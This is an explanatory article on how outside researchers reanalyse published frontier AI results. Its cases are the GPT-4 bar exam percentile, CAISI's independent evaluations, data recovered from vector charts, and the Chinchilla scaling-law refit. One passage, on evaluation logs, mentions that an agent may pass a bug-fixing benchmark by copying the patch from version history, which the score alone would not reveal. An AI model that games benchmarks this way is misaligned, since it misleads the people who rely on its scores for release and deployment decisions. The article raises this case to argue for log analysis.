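# Reanalysis of Published Frontier AI Results by Outside Researchers

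## What reanalysis is and what outsiders have to work with

Reanalysis means analysing data, outputs or figures that other people have produced, without repeating the original experiment. It matters in AI research mainly because very few organisations can afford to train a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time), but anyone can check whether a stated conclusion follows from a published chart, equation, score table or record of a test run.

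### The bar exam percentile

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, for example, it announced that the model had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, the licensing test for lawyers in much of the United States, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. The ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* gave the score as 297 out of 400; other accounts give 298. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and its percentile doesn't show what AI can do in law today.

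A percentile is the share of some group that scored lower, so it depends on the group. The body that writes the bar exam publishes no score distribution. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Eric Martínez (2024) found no source for GPT-4's percentile in OpenAI's technical report, only a footnote in a draft paper by the people who had run the simulated exam. They had used a chart for the February 2019 Illinois bar exam, on which a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile. But people who failed in July retake the exam in February, and repeaters score much lower than first-timers. In February 2021, 426 of the 710 people who sat the Illinois exam were repeaters. On a July chart for the same state, GPT-4's score is at about the 68th percentile.

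Martínez then estimated two percentiles for which no chart exists. He assumed that first-time takers' scores follow a normal distribution, took its mean (287.6) from official data, and worked out its spread from New York's pass mark and pass rate. Against first-timers GPT-4 came out at about the 62nd percentile, and against those who passed, at about the 45th. Anyone can check the last step. Of 100 first-timers, about 31 score below 270, the most common pass mark, and about 62 score below GPT-4. That leaves 69 who pass, of whom 31 did worse than the model, and 31/69 is 45%. (The paper's abstract has 48%, which matches the entry in its own table for a score of 300.)

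Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023) reported that Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito, two of the researchers behind the original figure, stood by it. They called the 90th percentile conservative because they had left out GPT-4's high essay scores and had compared the model with people who studied before the pandemic. Neither reason is relevant to the choice of February over July test takers, which alone changes the result by about 22 points. The right percentile still depends on whether GPT-4 is being compared with lawyers, represented by people who passed, or with candidates, represented by everyone who took the July exam. OpenAI's wording, "test takers", fits the July figure best.

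### Reanalysis, replication and independent evaluation

All of that took the score as given. Martínez also replicated part of it, meaning he ran the experiment again to see whether the result recurred. He gave GPT-4 the official multiple-choice questions in 50 trials, and it got 75.6% right. The original team had run 18 trials and got 75.7%. He could not settle the essay half, because the original graders had worked without the official rubric, comparing GPT-4's essays with sample "good" answers whose own marks nobody knew.

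Replication requires the means to run the experiment. Rerunning an exam takes access to the model and some time, but testing a claim about training can mean training hundreds of new models. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models to find out how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training data, then trained a large model, Chinchilla, to test the answer.

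An independent evaluation is a new test of the model itself, on tasks the evaluator chooses. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro this way. The model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, according to the developer's own figures. CAISI (2026) fixed its set of benchmarks before seeing results, included some that are not public, and put the lag at about eight months. A reanalysis of DeepSeek's table could not have found that gap, because the table didn't include the tests that revealed it. But an independent evaluation needs access to the model, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) observes that developers decide who gets access and in what form. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators in their laboratories, though *Key Institutional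 Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) still describes the practice as dependent on the goodwill of a few firms.

Outside researchers don't need permission to reanalyze public material. A reanalysis can show whether the published evidence supports the published conclusion. If the original runs had a fault that can't be detected from the numbers, the reanalysis will be affected by it too.

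Terminology varies by field. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses "reproducibility" for getting the same result from the same data and code, and "replicability" for getting a consistent result from new data. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) adds "robust" for results that hold up under a different analysis of the same data. Reanalysis includes checks of both reproducibility and robustness. Authors often use these terms more loosely. For example, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) call *Chinchilla Scaling* "a replication attempt", though they trained no models and worked from a published chart.

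A reanalysis also depends on the analyst's choices. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel and colleagues (2026) gave the data of 100 published studies to at least five analysts each. Of the reanalyses, 34% came within a narrow tolerance of the original result, although 74% reached the same conclusion and 2% reached the opposite one. A different result is therefore weak evidence of a mistake in the original. The critic has to show why the original choice was worse, as Martínez could with the February repeaters.

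People outside the laboratories act on these results. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that developers can typically afford to train a very large model only once, so an error in the formula that divides the budget carries over into the finished model. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) write in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that benchmark scores influence decisions about release, funding and deployment. Forecasters extend published trends and have to decide whether new abilities appear suddenly as models grow. A government weighing export rules will interpret a lag of eight months differently from a lag of two.

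### The materials

How far an outsider can get with a reanalysis depends mostly on what the original team released. The best data on this come from the social sciences. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that checkers at least approximately reproduced the published result for 91% of papers that shared both data and code, and for 38% of papers where they had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. The materials available for AI results are listed below, roughly from poorest to richest.

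| Material | The question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Bitmap figure (a chart stored as pixels) | Does the plotted trend have about the size and slope that the text gives it? |
| Vector figure (a chart stored as shapes with coordinates) | What were the individual data points, and does the authors' formula pass through them? |
| Fitted equation | What does the formula imply for other model sizes and budgets, and does that agree with the authors' other results? |
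| Source files (the manuscript's code, scripts, spreadsheets) | Which unrounded values and which steps produced the printed numbers? |
| Table of average scores | Does the ranking of models, or the trend over time, survive another way of combining the tests? |
| Item-level results (the outcome for each separate question) | Which questions separate two models, and could the gap between them be chance? |
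| Evaluation logs (the full record of a test run) | Did the model solve the task, find a shortcut, or fail because a tool was broken? |
| Weights (the trained model's own numbers) | What does the model do on a task that nobody has tried on it? |

The order is only rough, and the materials complement each other. Besiroglu and colleagues read the position and colour of each point from a vector chart, but the colour scale had only 256 shades, so they could recover each loss value only to within about 0.01. They also found comments in the manuscript's source files that gave numbers to more decimal places than the printed paper.

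Logs are a different kind of material from those above them in the table. A log contains the instructions, each step and tool call, and the grading, whereas a score records only whether the run passed or failed. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of an agent that fixes a software bug. The agent gets the same score whether it understood the fault or copied the patch from the project's version history.

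Outsiders who have a model's weights can go beyond reanalysis and run their own experiments. For *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the Chinese model and ran it on its own servers. CAISI first repeated two of the developer's reported results to check that it had set the model up correctly, then gave the model private tests. Firms don't release the weights of most leading American models, and they also withhold much of the other material that outsiders could use.

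### The scaling-law formula

Much of the work on published training results concerns one equation. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and lower is better. Hoffmann and colleagues proposed this form:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. D is the number of tokens, the word-sized pieces of text that the model trains on. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text. A/N^α shrinks as N grows and B/D^β shrinks as D grows, both at a slowing rate.

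The published fit had E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. Outsiders later corrected these values, but they are good enough for an example. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25, or about 1.99. Compared with Chinchilla, Gopher's larger size lowers its loss by 0.03 and its shorter training raises it by 0.09.

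Training the two models took about the same amount of compute. Compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, and is approximately 6ND. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The model does about 2 to process the token, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass, in which the training program works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about 4 more. For Chinchilla, 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion is about 5.9 × 10²³. The same calculation for Gopher gives 5.0 × 10²³, and a fuller count brings the two totals closer together.

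With C fixed, a larger N means a smaller D. The best division is the point where shifting another one per cent from data to size would lower the size penalty as much as it raises the data penalty, which happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Combining this with C = 6ND shows that the best model size grows in proportion to C^a, where a = β/(α + β). If α and β are equal, a is one half, and a compute budget a hundred times larger should go to a model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much text.

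The ratio D/N, tokens per parameter, shows how a developer divided a training budget between data and model size. It is 20 for Chinchilla and about 1 for Gopher. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, lists the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 at about 1,875. A ratio of 20 is the target for the lowest loss from a given training budget, but Llama 3's higher ratio still makes sense because a small model trained for very long is cheaper to run for as long as people use it.

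### Error bars and held-out data

Any estimate fitted to data would differ slightly with other data. A confidence interval is a range around an estimate, computed by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of cases, often 95%. In the bar exam replication, the interval was 74.7 to 76.4 for Martínez's 75.6% and 74.2 to 77.1 for the original 75.7%. Each estimate lies well inside the other's interval, and a direct statistical test found no difference between the two.

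No simple textbook formula gives the interval for a quantity like the exponent a, so analysts use the bootstrap. Besiroglu and colleagues had 240 training runs. They drew 240 at random from that set, putting each run back after drawing it, so some runs came up several times and others never. They then fitted the formula to the draw. They did this 4,000 times, and the spread of the answers gave a standard error of 0.018 around an estimate of 0.51, which makes the 80% interval about 0.05 wide. Intervals narrow with the square root of the number of observations, so four times as many runs would halve the width. The bootstrap measures only this sampling variation, so the interval does not widen to reflect errors such as a point misread from a chart or a formula of the wrong shape.

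Testing on held-out data helps detect a formula with the wrong shape. The analyst sets some observations aside, fits the formula to the rest and compares its predictions with the held-out observations. For scaling laws, this usually means fitting the small runs and predicting the large ones, since that is how laboratories use the formula. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) ran this test on the Chinchilla formula, using the runs recovered from the chart. The formula described the data well when fitted to all the runs, but when it was fitted only to smaller runs, its predictions for larger ones got worse as the gap in compute grew. A close fit to known points is therefore weak evidence for a forecast far beyond them.

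### Ability minus difficulty

Test scores need a different model, because a score of 70% on an easy test and 70% on a hard one mean different things. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates the test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. In its simplest version the chance of success depends only on ability θ minus difficulty δ:

p = 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ))

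This is the logistic curve, an S-shape between 0 and 1. The chance of success is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, 88% when it is two units higher, and 27% when it is one unit lower. Each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds (the ratio of successes to failures) by about 2.7.

CAISI fitted this model to 35 AI systems on 16 benchmarks and scaled the scores so that a 200-point lead means about three times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, the fitted curve gives Opus 4.6 odds of about three to one, or 76%, and GPT-5.5 odds of about fourteen to one, or 93%. Because each system gets a single score, the model cannot show that one system is better than another at some tasks and worse at others. In the same results,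 DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on a set of competition mathematics problems, 97% to 92%, but lost to it on a private programming test, 44% to 60%.

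## Recovering numbers from published figures

Laboratories often publish the results of training runs only as points on a chart. How well an outsider can recover the numbers depends first on the chart's file format.

A bitmap stores only pixels, so a person or a program has to find each data point and estimate its centre. The resolution limits the precision of that estimate, and a point covered by another can't be recovered. A vector file is a list of drawing instructions, which for a scatter plot include the position of every point, even those underneath others. Hamlin (2022) writes in *Vector graphics extraction and analysis of electrical resistance data in Nature* that a chart is probably a vector chart if a reader can select its text with the mouse.

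Hamlin, a physicist, wanted to examine a claimed room-temperature superconductor whose discoverers had not released their raw resistance data. He first tested the method on a chart whose original files he had, choosing a curve mostly hidden by others. The recovered points matched the measurements to within the rounding of the coordinates, which he compares to a resolution of about 1,000 pixels per inch. A good journal bitmap has about 600 and would have lost the hidden points.

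### From coordinates to values

Derek Jones's blog post *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication using the pdf* (The Shape of Code, 2024) prints a few of the drawing instructions for a chart in the Chinchilla paper. The file defines a circle once, then for each training run sets a fill colour, moves to a position and draws the circle. The first position is (154.0359, 299.7659) in the file's own units. The next is given as a step of −2.4322 horizontally and −34.8835 vertically, which puts the second run at (151.6037, 264.8824). Each later position is also given as a step from the previous one, so a script that misses one step misplaces every point after it.

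These coordinates are positions on a page, and the analyst has to convert them to the quantities on the axes. A plotting program places a value v at the coordinate

u = av + b

where a is the number of page units per unit of v, and b is the position of zero. On a logarithmic axis, log v takes the place of v. The same a and b apply to every point and every tick mark on the axis, so two ticks with known values are enough to find them. The analyst then inverts the formula, v = (u − b)/a, and applies it to each point. Further ticks provide a check, because a misread label won't fall on the line through the others.

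The vertical axis of the Chinchilla chart shows model size on a log scale. Besiroglu and colleagues placed its 10 billion label at u = 124.290 and its 1 billion label at u = 221.707, measured down from the top. A tenfold change in size therefore spans 97.417 units. In the formula u = a log₁₀(size) + b, this gives a = −97.417 and b = 124.290 + 10 × 97.417 = 1098.460. The formula puts the 100 million label at 1098.460 − 8 × 97.417 = 319.124, and they placed it at 319.125.

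Suppose a marker sits at u = 180. Its log size is (1098.460 − 180)/97.417 = 9.428, so the model has 10^9.428, or about 2.68 billion, parameters. An error of one unit in the position would change the parameter count by 2.4% anywhere on the axis, because equal distances on a log scale are equal ratios. The horizontal axis shows training compute. If this marker is at 10²¹ FLOP, the relation C = 6ND gives about 62 billion training tokens. Any error in the model size causes an opposite error in the token count.

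The chart shows each run's loss by the colour of its marker, not on either axis, with a colour bar at the side as the key. The analyst records the shade at each position along the bar and converts positions to losses as on any other axis. Matching a marker's shade to the bar then gives the run's loss.

### The 245 Chinchilla runs

Besiroglu and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI recovered the data behind Figure 4 of the Chinchilla paper. They downloaded the PDF, converted it to SVG, a vector format made of readable text tags, and wrote a script to collect the position and fill colour of each circle. They recovered 245 training runs this way, but left five out of their main fit because those runs had unusually high losses and very little training text for the size of their models.

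The loss values are less precise than the rest of the data because the colour bar has only 256 shades. The bar runs from 2.00 to 5.00 on a log scale, so each shade covers about 0.36% of the loss, or 0.007 at the bottom of the bar and 0.018 at the top. The PDF records each fill colour to eight decimal places, but the extra digits don't help with so few shades to match. An error of 0.01 isn't trivial, since the losses that the published formula gives for Chinchilla and Gopher differ by only 0.05. But the rounding errors go in both directions, so they should mostly cancel over 245 runs.

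Errors in model size would not cancel in this way. The vertical axis has labels but no tick marks, so Besiroglu and colleagues assumed that the middle of each label was level with the value it named. If that assumption was wrong, the error would affect every run's model size in a regular pattern.

Jones thought the extraction by Besiroglu and colleagues was wrong, so he extracted the points again, this time straight from the PDF. His compute coordinates agreed with theirs to five decimal places, but his model sizes differed by about 10%. He had calibrated the vertical axis on the top edge of the plot, which he took to be 100 billion parameters, and on a dashed line labelled "40B". He concluded that they had misjudged the height of the label text, and published a correction.

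Besiroglu replied that the dashed line was at 39.5 or 39.6 billion. The caption by Hoffmann and colleagues gives 40 billion as the best model size their formula projects for Gopher's compute budget. That figure is rounded and was not meant as an axis mark. Jones checked the panel to the right, which has lines at known model sizes, and found that the dashed line was at 39.554 billion. He accepted that this explained the difference. In the coordinates that Besiroglu and colleagues had used, the line is at u = 66.113, for which the formula above also gives 39.55 billion.

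A 1% error in a reference line could produce a 10% error in the data because Jones's two reference points were less than half a factor of ten apart, on an axis that covers about three factors of ten. The two calibrations agree at 100 billion, at the top of the plot. Reading 39.554 billion as 40 billion stretches the scale from 97.4 to 98.6 units per factor of ten, so the discrepancy grows with distance from the top. It is about 3% for a model of 10 billion parameters and about 9% for one of 100 million.

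The fit hardly changed. With Jones's sizes, A went from 514.0 to 548.5 and B from 2115.2 to 2113.2, while E and both exponents stayed the same to two decimal places. In his bootstrap, E moved from 1.82 to 1.80 and α from 0.35 to 0.33, shifts of about one standard error or less, and β stayed at 0.37. Jones still calls these sizes "corrected" in his post, but they turned out to be the distorted ones, so his refit is best read as a test of how much a 10% error in model size matters. In a power law, a different A and a slightly different α can compensate for most of a regular stretch in a log axis. Calibration therefore can't explain Epoch AI's main result, that the recovered runs fit the published equation poorly.

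### Storage error and calibration error

Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, worked out how large the error of an extraction can be. A plotting program writes each coordinate with a fixed number of decimal places, so the stored coordinates lie on a grid with a spacing of Δ. The analyst knows a and b only to within some fraction ε. The recovered value v̂ then satisfies

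|v̂ − v| ≤ Δ/(2|a|) + ε(|v| + |b/a|)

apart from much smaller terms in ε². The first term is the storage error. Rounding moves a coordinate by at most half a grid step, and dividing by a converts that into units of v. The second is the calibration error: a wrong a shifts the value by up to ε|v|, and a wrong b shifts it by up to ε|b/a|.

An axis from 0 to 10 that is 300 units long and starts at u = 90 has a = 30 and b = 90. Matplotlib, the most widely used Python plotting library, writes marker positions in PDF files to ten decimal places, so the storage error on this axis is about 2 × 10⁻¹². If ε is 0.001, the calibration error at v = 5 is 0.001 × (5 + 3) = 0.008, which is several billion times larger than the storage error.

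Calibration is the weak step because it relies on printed labels. The file gives each tick's position to many decimals, but a label such as "0.5" gives the tick's value only to the precision printed. The "40B" line is an extreme case. Sun and Xiao put the resulting error at between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the axis range, which they describe as three to four significant figures. On a log axis, that precision applies to log v. If the axis covers three factors of ten, an error of a thousandth of its range is 0.003 in log v, or about 0.7% in v, so the third figure is already doubtful for a chart like Chinchilla's.

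Plotting programs differ widely in how precisely they store the positions of points. Sun and Xiao plotted known data with several programs, extracted the points and compared them with the originals. They also checked two published figures made with commercial software against the data the original researchers had deposited. Each additional bit in the table doubles the number of positions the file can record along an axis.

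| Program and format | Bits | Median relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Matplotlib, PDF | about 42 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Matplotlib, SVG | about 32 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| PGFPlots (a LaTeX package), PDF | about 25 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Matplotlib, PostScript | about 19 | 9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| R, PDF through cairo_pdf | about 18 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| R, PDF through pdf() | about 14.5 | 7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| MATLAB, published figure | not measured | 0.12% |
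| OriginLab, published figure | not measured | 0.25% |

The export format can matter as much as the program. Matplotlib keeps ten decimal places for markers in a PDF and three in PostScript. Sun and Xiao write that PostScript leaves three or four significant figures, but the error in their table corresponds to about six. If the program used the common 32-bit format, a file with more than 24 bits of precision can be used to recover the exact number it held in memory. Storage error matters little for refitting a scaling law, though, because even the worst in the table is far smaller than the calibration error in the two published figures.

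Hamlin used software to convert a PDF to SVG, as did Besiroglu and colleagues, and this also loses some precision. Sun and Xiao found that the conversion discards 10 to 14 bits, and that a common converter leaves matplotlib markers with about 28 bits, which is still a precision of one part in 270 million. Jones complained that the conversion rearranges the file's internal structure, and he thought Besiroglu and colleagues were lucky to get an SVG that was easy to process.

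### Checking an extraction

Sun and Xiao's program, FigVerify, reads the PDF directly and calibrates each panel without human help. It finds the panel's frame, collects the text below and to the left of the frame, and turns the labels into numbers. The PDF stores a label such as 10⁹ as a "10" and a small raised "9". The program has to combine these without also combining two neighbouring tick labels, "10" and "15", into 10¹⁵. It then fits a linear and a logarithmic map to the labels and keeps whichever fits better. If neither fits well, or if it can read fewer than two labels on an axis, it reports the panel as uncalibrated.

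It then redraws the recovered data with the same plotting library and compares the markers, lines and ticks in the new file with those in the original, instruction by instruction. If 20 unrelated points each have about a thousand distinguishable positions on each axis, the probability that they all match by chance is at most 2⁻⁴⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹²⁰. This assumes that the points are independent, so Sun and Xiao exclude sequences such as 1, 2, 3, which unrelated charts often share.

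Redrawing is a strong test of whether the program read every position correctly, but a much weaker test of calibration, because the comparison ignores text, including the numbers on the axes. If the program misread millions as billions throughout, the redrawn points would still land in the same places.

Comparing the recovered numbers with independent data tests both steps. Sun and Xiao used the 2018 results of Planck, a space telescope that mapped the faint radiation left over from the early universe. The Planck team published a chart and a data file of its temperature spectrum, which shows how strongly that radiation varies at different angular scales. FigVerify recovered the values of the chart's markers without using the file, and they matched the file to about one part in a billion. The calibration error was almost zero, which Sun and Xiao say can happen when an axis has enough ticks.

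Their other test was the Keeling curve, the record of carbon dioxide in the air above Mauna Loa in Hawaii. They recovered the values from a recent preprint that plots the curve as a continuous line, and compared them with the official monthly values. The difference was about 0.05% of the axis range, or 0.05 parts per million on an axis covering 100 parts per million. Sun and Xiao attribute it to calibration, since a smooth line constrains the axis map less than separate markers do.

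The Planck result is close to a best case. In a larger comparison covering several plotting programs, values recovered from figures had a median error of about 0.09% against the deposited data. Sun and Xiao also recovered 115 runs from a different Chinchilla chart, and a refit to those runs supported the Epoch AI analysis.

### What extraction cannot repair

Extracting data from a figure can at best recover the points plotted in it. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 245 of the more than 400 Chinchilla runs from the chart, so they describe their dataset as a subset. If the missing runs behaved differently from the plotted ones, the extracted data would not show it. Measuring the 245 points more carefully or bootstrapping them would not solve this problem.

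A model's loss fluctuates from one training step to the next, and Hoffmann and colleagues smoothed the curves before they took the final values and drew the chart. The losses extracted from the chart are therefore smoothed, and an outsider can't recover the original fluctuations or check whether a different smoothing method would have changed the ranking of two runs that finished close together.

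The authors may also have plotted their data wrongly, a possibility that Besiroglu and colleagues raised about the Chinchilla chart. In *PlotGround*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test of chart reading from biology preprints with deposited source data. While checking 1,205 candidate questions, they found 8 figures that disagreed with their source files. Outside researchers can detect such an error only by checking the source file or by noticing that the plotted values contradict something else in the paper.

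Overlapping points are often recoverable, since a vector file normally keeps a separate instruction for each. But two runs can't be told apart by position if their coordinates round to the same stored position, and FigVerify flags points hidden by others instead of guessing their values. Authors also sometimes save a crowded scatter plot as a bitmap inside a PDF, because thousands of separate circles are slow to display. The axis text in such a chart is still selectable, so the chart passes Hamlin's quick test even though its points are only pixels.

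When a laboratory releases a chart only as an image, anyone who wants the values has to estimate them from the pixels, and AI models can now do much of this work. Zhang and colleagues gave sixteen models 1,119 questions about single values in real figures. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, came within 5% of the true value on 87.5% of them and within 2% on 73.8%. Log axes, which most scaling-law charts use, often caused errors. In one case a model read 300 where the true value was about 253. Models also tended to answer with the nearest labelled tick. For a bar that reached 4.99 on an axis labelled up to 4, eight of the sixteen answered exactly 4.

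The models received each figure at no more than 1,600 pixels on its longer side, so careful work on a larger image could give more accurate readings. But a 2% error in a loss of 2.5 is 0.05, equal to the predicted gap between Chinchilla and Gopher. Readings with errors of that size can be used to check the rough slope of a trend over several orders of magnitude in compute, though they are too coarse for refitting the equation behind it.

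## Refitting the Chinchilla scaling law

Besiroglu and colleagues extracted data on the Chinchilla runs from a chart to repeat one step of the original analysis, fitting the formula L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. Their coefficients differed from the published ones and implied that a large model should train on a different amount of text. A Chinchilla co-author then confirmed that the published fit was faulty.

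### Three estimates of one exponent

Hoffmann and colleagues claimed that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, so a developer who doubles the size of a model should also double its training text. This contradicted a 2020 scaling law by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, which many developers were then following. Under Kaplan's law, a developer with ten times as much compute should train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. If the best model size is proportional to C^a, where C is compute, Kaplan's law has a = 0.73 and equal growth means a = 0.5.

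Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a in three ways. For the training-curve method, they trained models of 70 million to 10 billion parameters, each for four lengths of time, and found which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. For the IsoFLOP method, they fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes at each, and located the size with the lowest loss. For the parametric method, they fitted the formula for L(N, D) to the final losses from both sets of runs and used it to calculate the best size.

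| Method | Exponent a | 80% interval for a | Tokens per parameter for a 67-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training curves | 0.50 | 0.488 to 0.502 | 22 |
| IsoFLOP | 0.49 | 0.462 to 0.534 | 25 |
| Parametric | 0.46 | 0.454 to 0.455 | 61 |

The last column is the token count projected in the Chinchilla paper divided by the number of parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues called the three sets of predictions comparable, which is fair for the exponents but not for the token counts. For a model of 10 trillion parameters, the IsoFLOP method projects 292 trillion tokens and the parametric method 1,425 trillion.

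Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the parametric method favoured smaller models than their other two methods did. Their explanation was that the best model size seemed to grow more slowly at high compute budgets, and the parametric fit gave more weight to runs at those budgets. This was plausible, but when Besiroglu and colleagues used the same method on the recovered runs, most of the gap disappeared.

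The interval for the parametric method was also strange. It is 0.001 wide, while the intervals for the other two methods are 0.014 and 0.072 wide. It doesn't contain the method's own estimate, since the unrounded coefficients give a = 0.4565. Schaeffer (2023) remarked on its narrowness in online reading notes on the paper, more than a year before the refit appeared.

### How the parametric fit works

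The fit compares logarithms of losses. Taking the logarithm of the formula gives

log L̂ = LSE(log A − α log N, log B − β log D, log E)

where L̂ is the predicted loss and LSE, short for log-sum-exp, means log(eˣ + eʸ + eᶻ) for three inputs x, y and z. This is the same formula rewritten, because raising e to the power log A − α log N gives back A/N^α. In this form the search runs over log A, log B and log E, so A, B and E can never become negative.

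For each run i, the residual rᵢ is the predicted log loss minus the observed log loss. A residual of 0.01 is an error of about 1% in the loss. The fit chooses the five coefficients that minimise the sum of Huber(rᵢ) over all runs, where

Huber(r) = r²/2 if |r| ≤ δ, and δ(|r| − δ/2) otherwise.

The Huber loss penalizes small errors by their square and larger ones in proportion to their size. Hoffmann and colleagues set the threshold between the two, δ, to 0.001, so the proportional penalty applies once the formula's prediction is off by 0.1%. A run with a 10% error then counts about ten times as much as one with a 1% error, whereas with ordinary least squares it would count a hundred times as much. They report that a larger δ made the formula fit the small runs too closely and predict large held-out runs badly.

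No equation gives the minimum directly, so Hoffmann and colleagues searched for it with L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that starts from a guess and moves downhill until the gains become negligible. This search can end in a valley that isn't the deepest, so they ran it from a grid of 4,500 starting points and kept the best result. The grid combined five values each for α and β (0 to 2), five for log E (−1 to 1), and six each for log A and log B (0 to 25).

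### The new coefficients

Besiroglu and colleagues used the same objective, δ and grid on 240 recovered runs. The refit column below has the unrounded values from their summary of the work.

| Coefficient | Published | Published, unrounded | Refit | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.693 | 1.8172 | about 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
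| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2085.43 | 1293.23 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

Hoffmann and colleagues gave no standard errors for their five coefficients, only intervals for a and for the matching exponent of the token count. The standard error for E is inferred here from the p-value Besiroglu and colleagues report for it. The first version of their paper gave A = 514.0 and B = 2115.2 for the refit, which differ from the later values by far less than the standard errors.

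B is five times larger in the refit, but only E and β differ significantly from the published values when each parameter is tested separately. An increase in B can be offset by an increase in β, giving nearly the same curve over the range of the data. A joint test of all five parameters shows a difference from the published values far larger than chance could explain.

To compare the two fits, Besiroglu and colleagues turned the Huber loss into a probability distribution in which small errors are more likely than large ones. They then ran a likelihood ratio test, which compares how probable the recovered losses are under each set of coefficients. The first version of the paper reported a p-value below 10⁻¹³⁵ against the published coefficients. The refit was closer to the data on 90% of runs. The published formula was off by about 0.05 on average, more than the 0.015 that reading losses from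 the colour scale could add at most.

The refit depends on leaving out five runs that used very little text for their model size. Besiroglu and colleagues repeated the fit with those runs included and concluded that nothing important changed, reporting a = 0.512 and a best ratio of 25.6 tokens per parameter. But the coefficients they print for this fit don't support that conclusion. B rises to about 12,530, with a standard error of about 61,650, and β rises to 0.452. With α at 0.345, these exponents give a = 0.57. The best ratio is then about 6 at the compute budget used for Gopher, and it reaches 25.6 only near 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, at the small end of the experiments. Five runs out of 245 can therefore change the forecast for large models substantially. There are reasons to leave them out, since their losses were up to 70% higher than those of other models with similar compute and nobody has explained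 why. But the refit alone is weaker evidence for a ratio of 20 than the paper implies.

### An interval that needed 600,000 runs

The argument about the interval depends much less on the recovered data. The bootstrap by Besiroglu and colleagues gave an 80% interval for *a* that was about 0.05 wide, 50 times wider than the published one. By the square-root rule, matching the published interval would take 50², or 2,500, times as many runs as the 240 they used. That is 600,000 runs, while Hoffmann and colleagues had somewhat more than 400.

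The paper first gives the factor as 2,500, then multiplies 240 by 2,116 and still gets 600,000, though the product is about 508,000. The 2,116 is 46², which comes from the unrounded width of 0.046 (2.56 standard errors of 0.018). The discrepancy doesn't affect the argument. With 400 runs, an interval about 0.036 wide would have been reasonable.

The original procedure could legitimately have produced a somewhat narrower interval, but not one fifty times narrower. Hoffmann and colleagues refitted the formula on 100 random samples, each with 80% of the data, and reported the 10th and 90th percentiles. If they drew each sample without replacement, the samples would overlap heavily and the interval would be about half as wide as an ordinary bootstrap's.

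Besiroglu and colleagues also considered whether the fit had included the hundreds of intermediate losses from each training run, which would have given it hundreds of thousands of data points. But Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that they used final losses. They had also matched the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, to each run's planned length. A loss from halfway through a long run is therefore worse than the final loss of a run planned to be half as long, so the two shouldn't go into the same fit. Successive losses from one run also aren't independent, and treating them as if they were would make the interval too narrow.

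### The best model for Gopher's budget

The coefficients matter most when someone uses them to plan a model. Gopher used 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP. With C = 6ND, the loss is lowest at

N = G(C/6)^a, where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) and a = β/(α+β)

and the number of tokens is D = (C/6)/N. Here C/6 is 9.6 × 10²².

For the refit, αA is 167.6 and βB is 762.9, which gives G = 0.1196. The exponent a is 0.5126, and 9.6 × 10²² raised to that power is 6.04 × 10¹¹. Multiplying this by G gives a model size of 72 billion parameters. The corresponding training set is 1.33 trillion tokens, or about 18 tokens per parameter. Both figures are very close to Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens.

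For the published fit with unrounded exponents, G is 1.300 and a is 0.4565. The best model then has 40 billion parameters and trains on 2.38 trillion tokens, about 59 per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues report the same size for this method, but they trained Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters, the upper end of the range their three methods gave, partly because a larger model needed less data.

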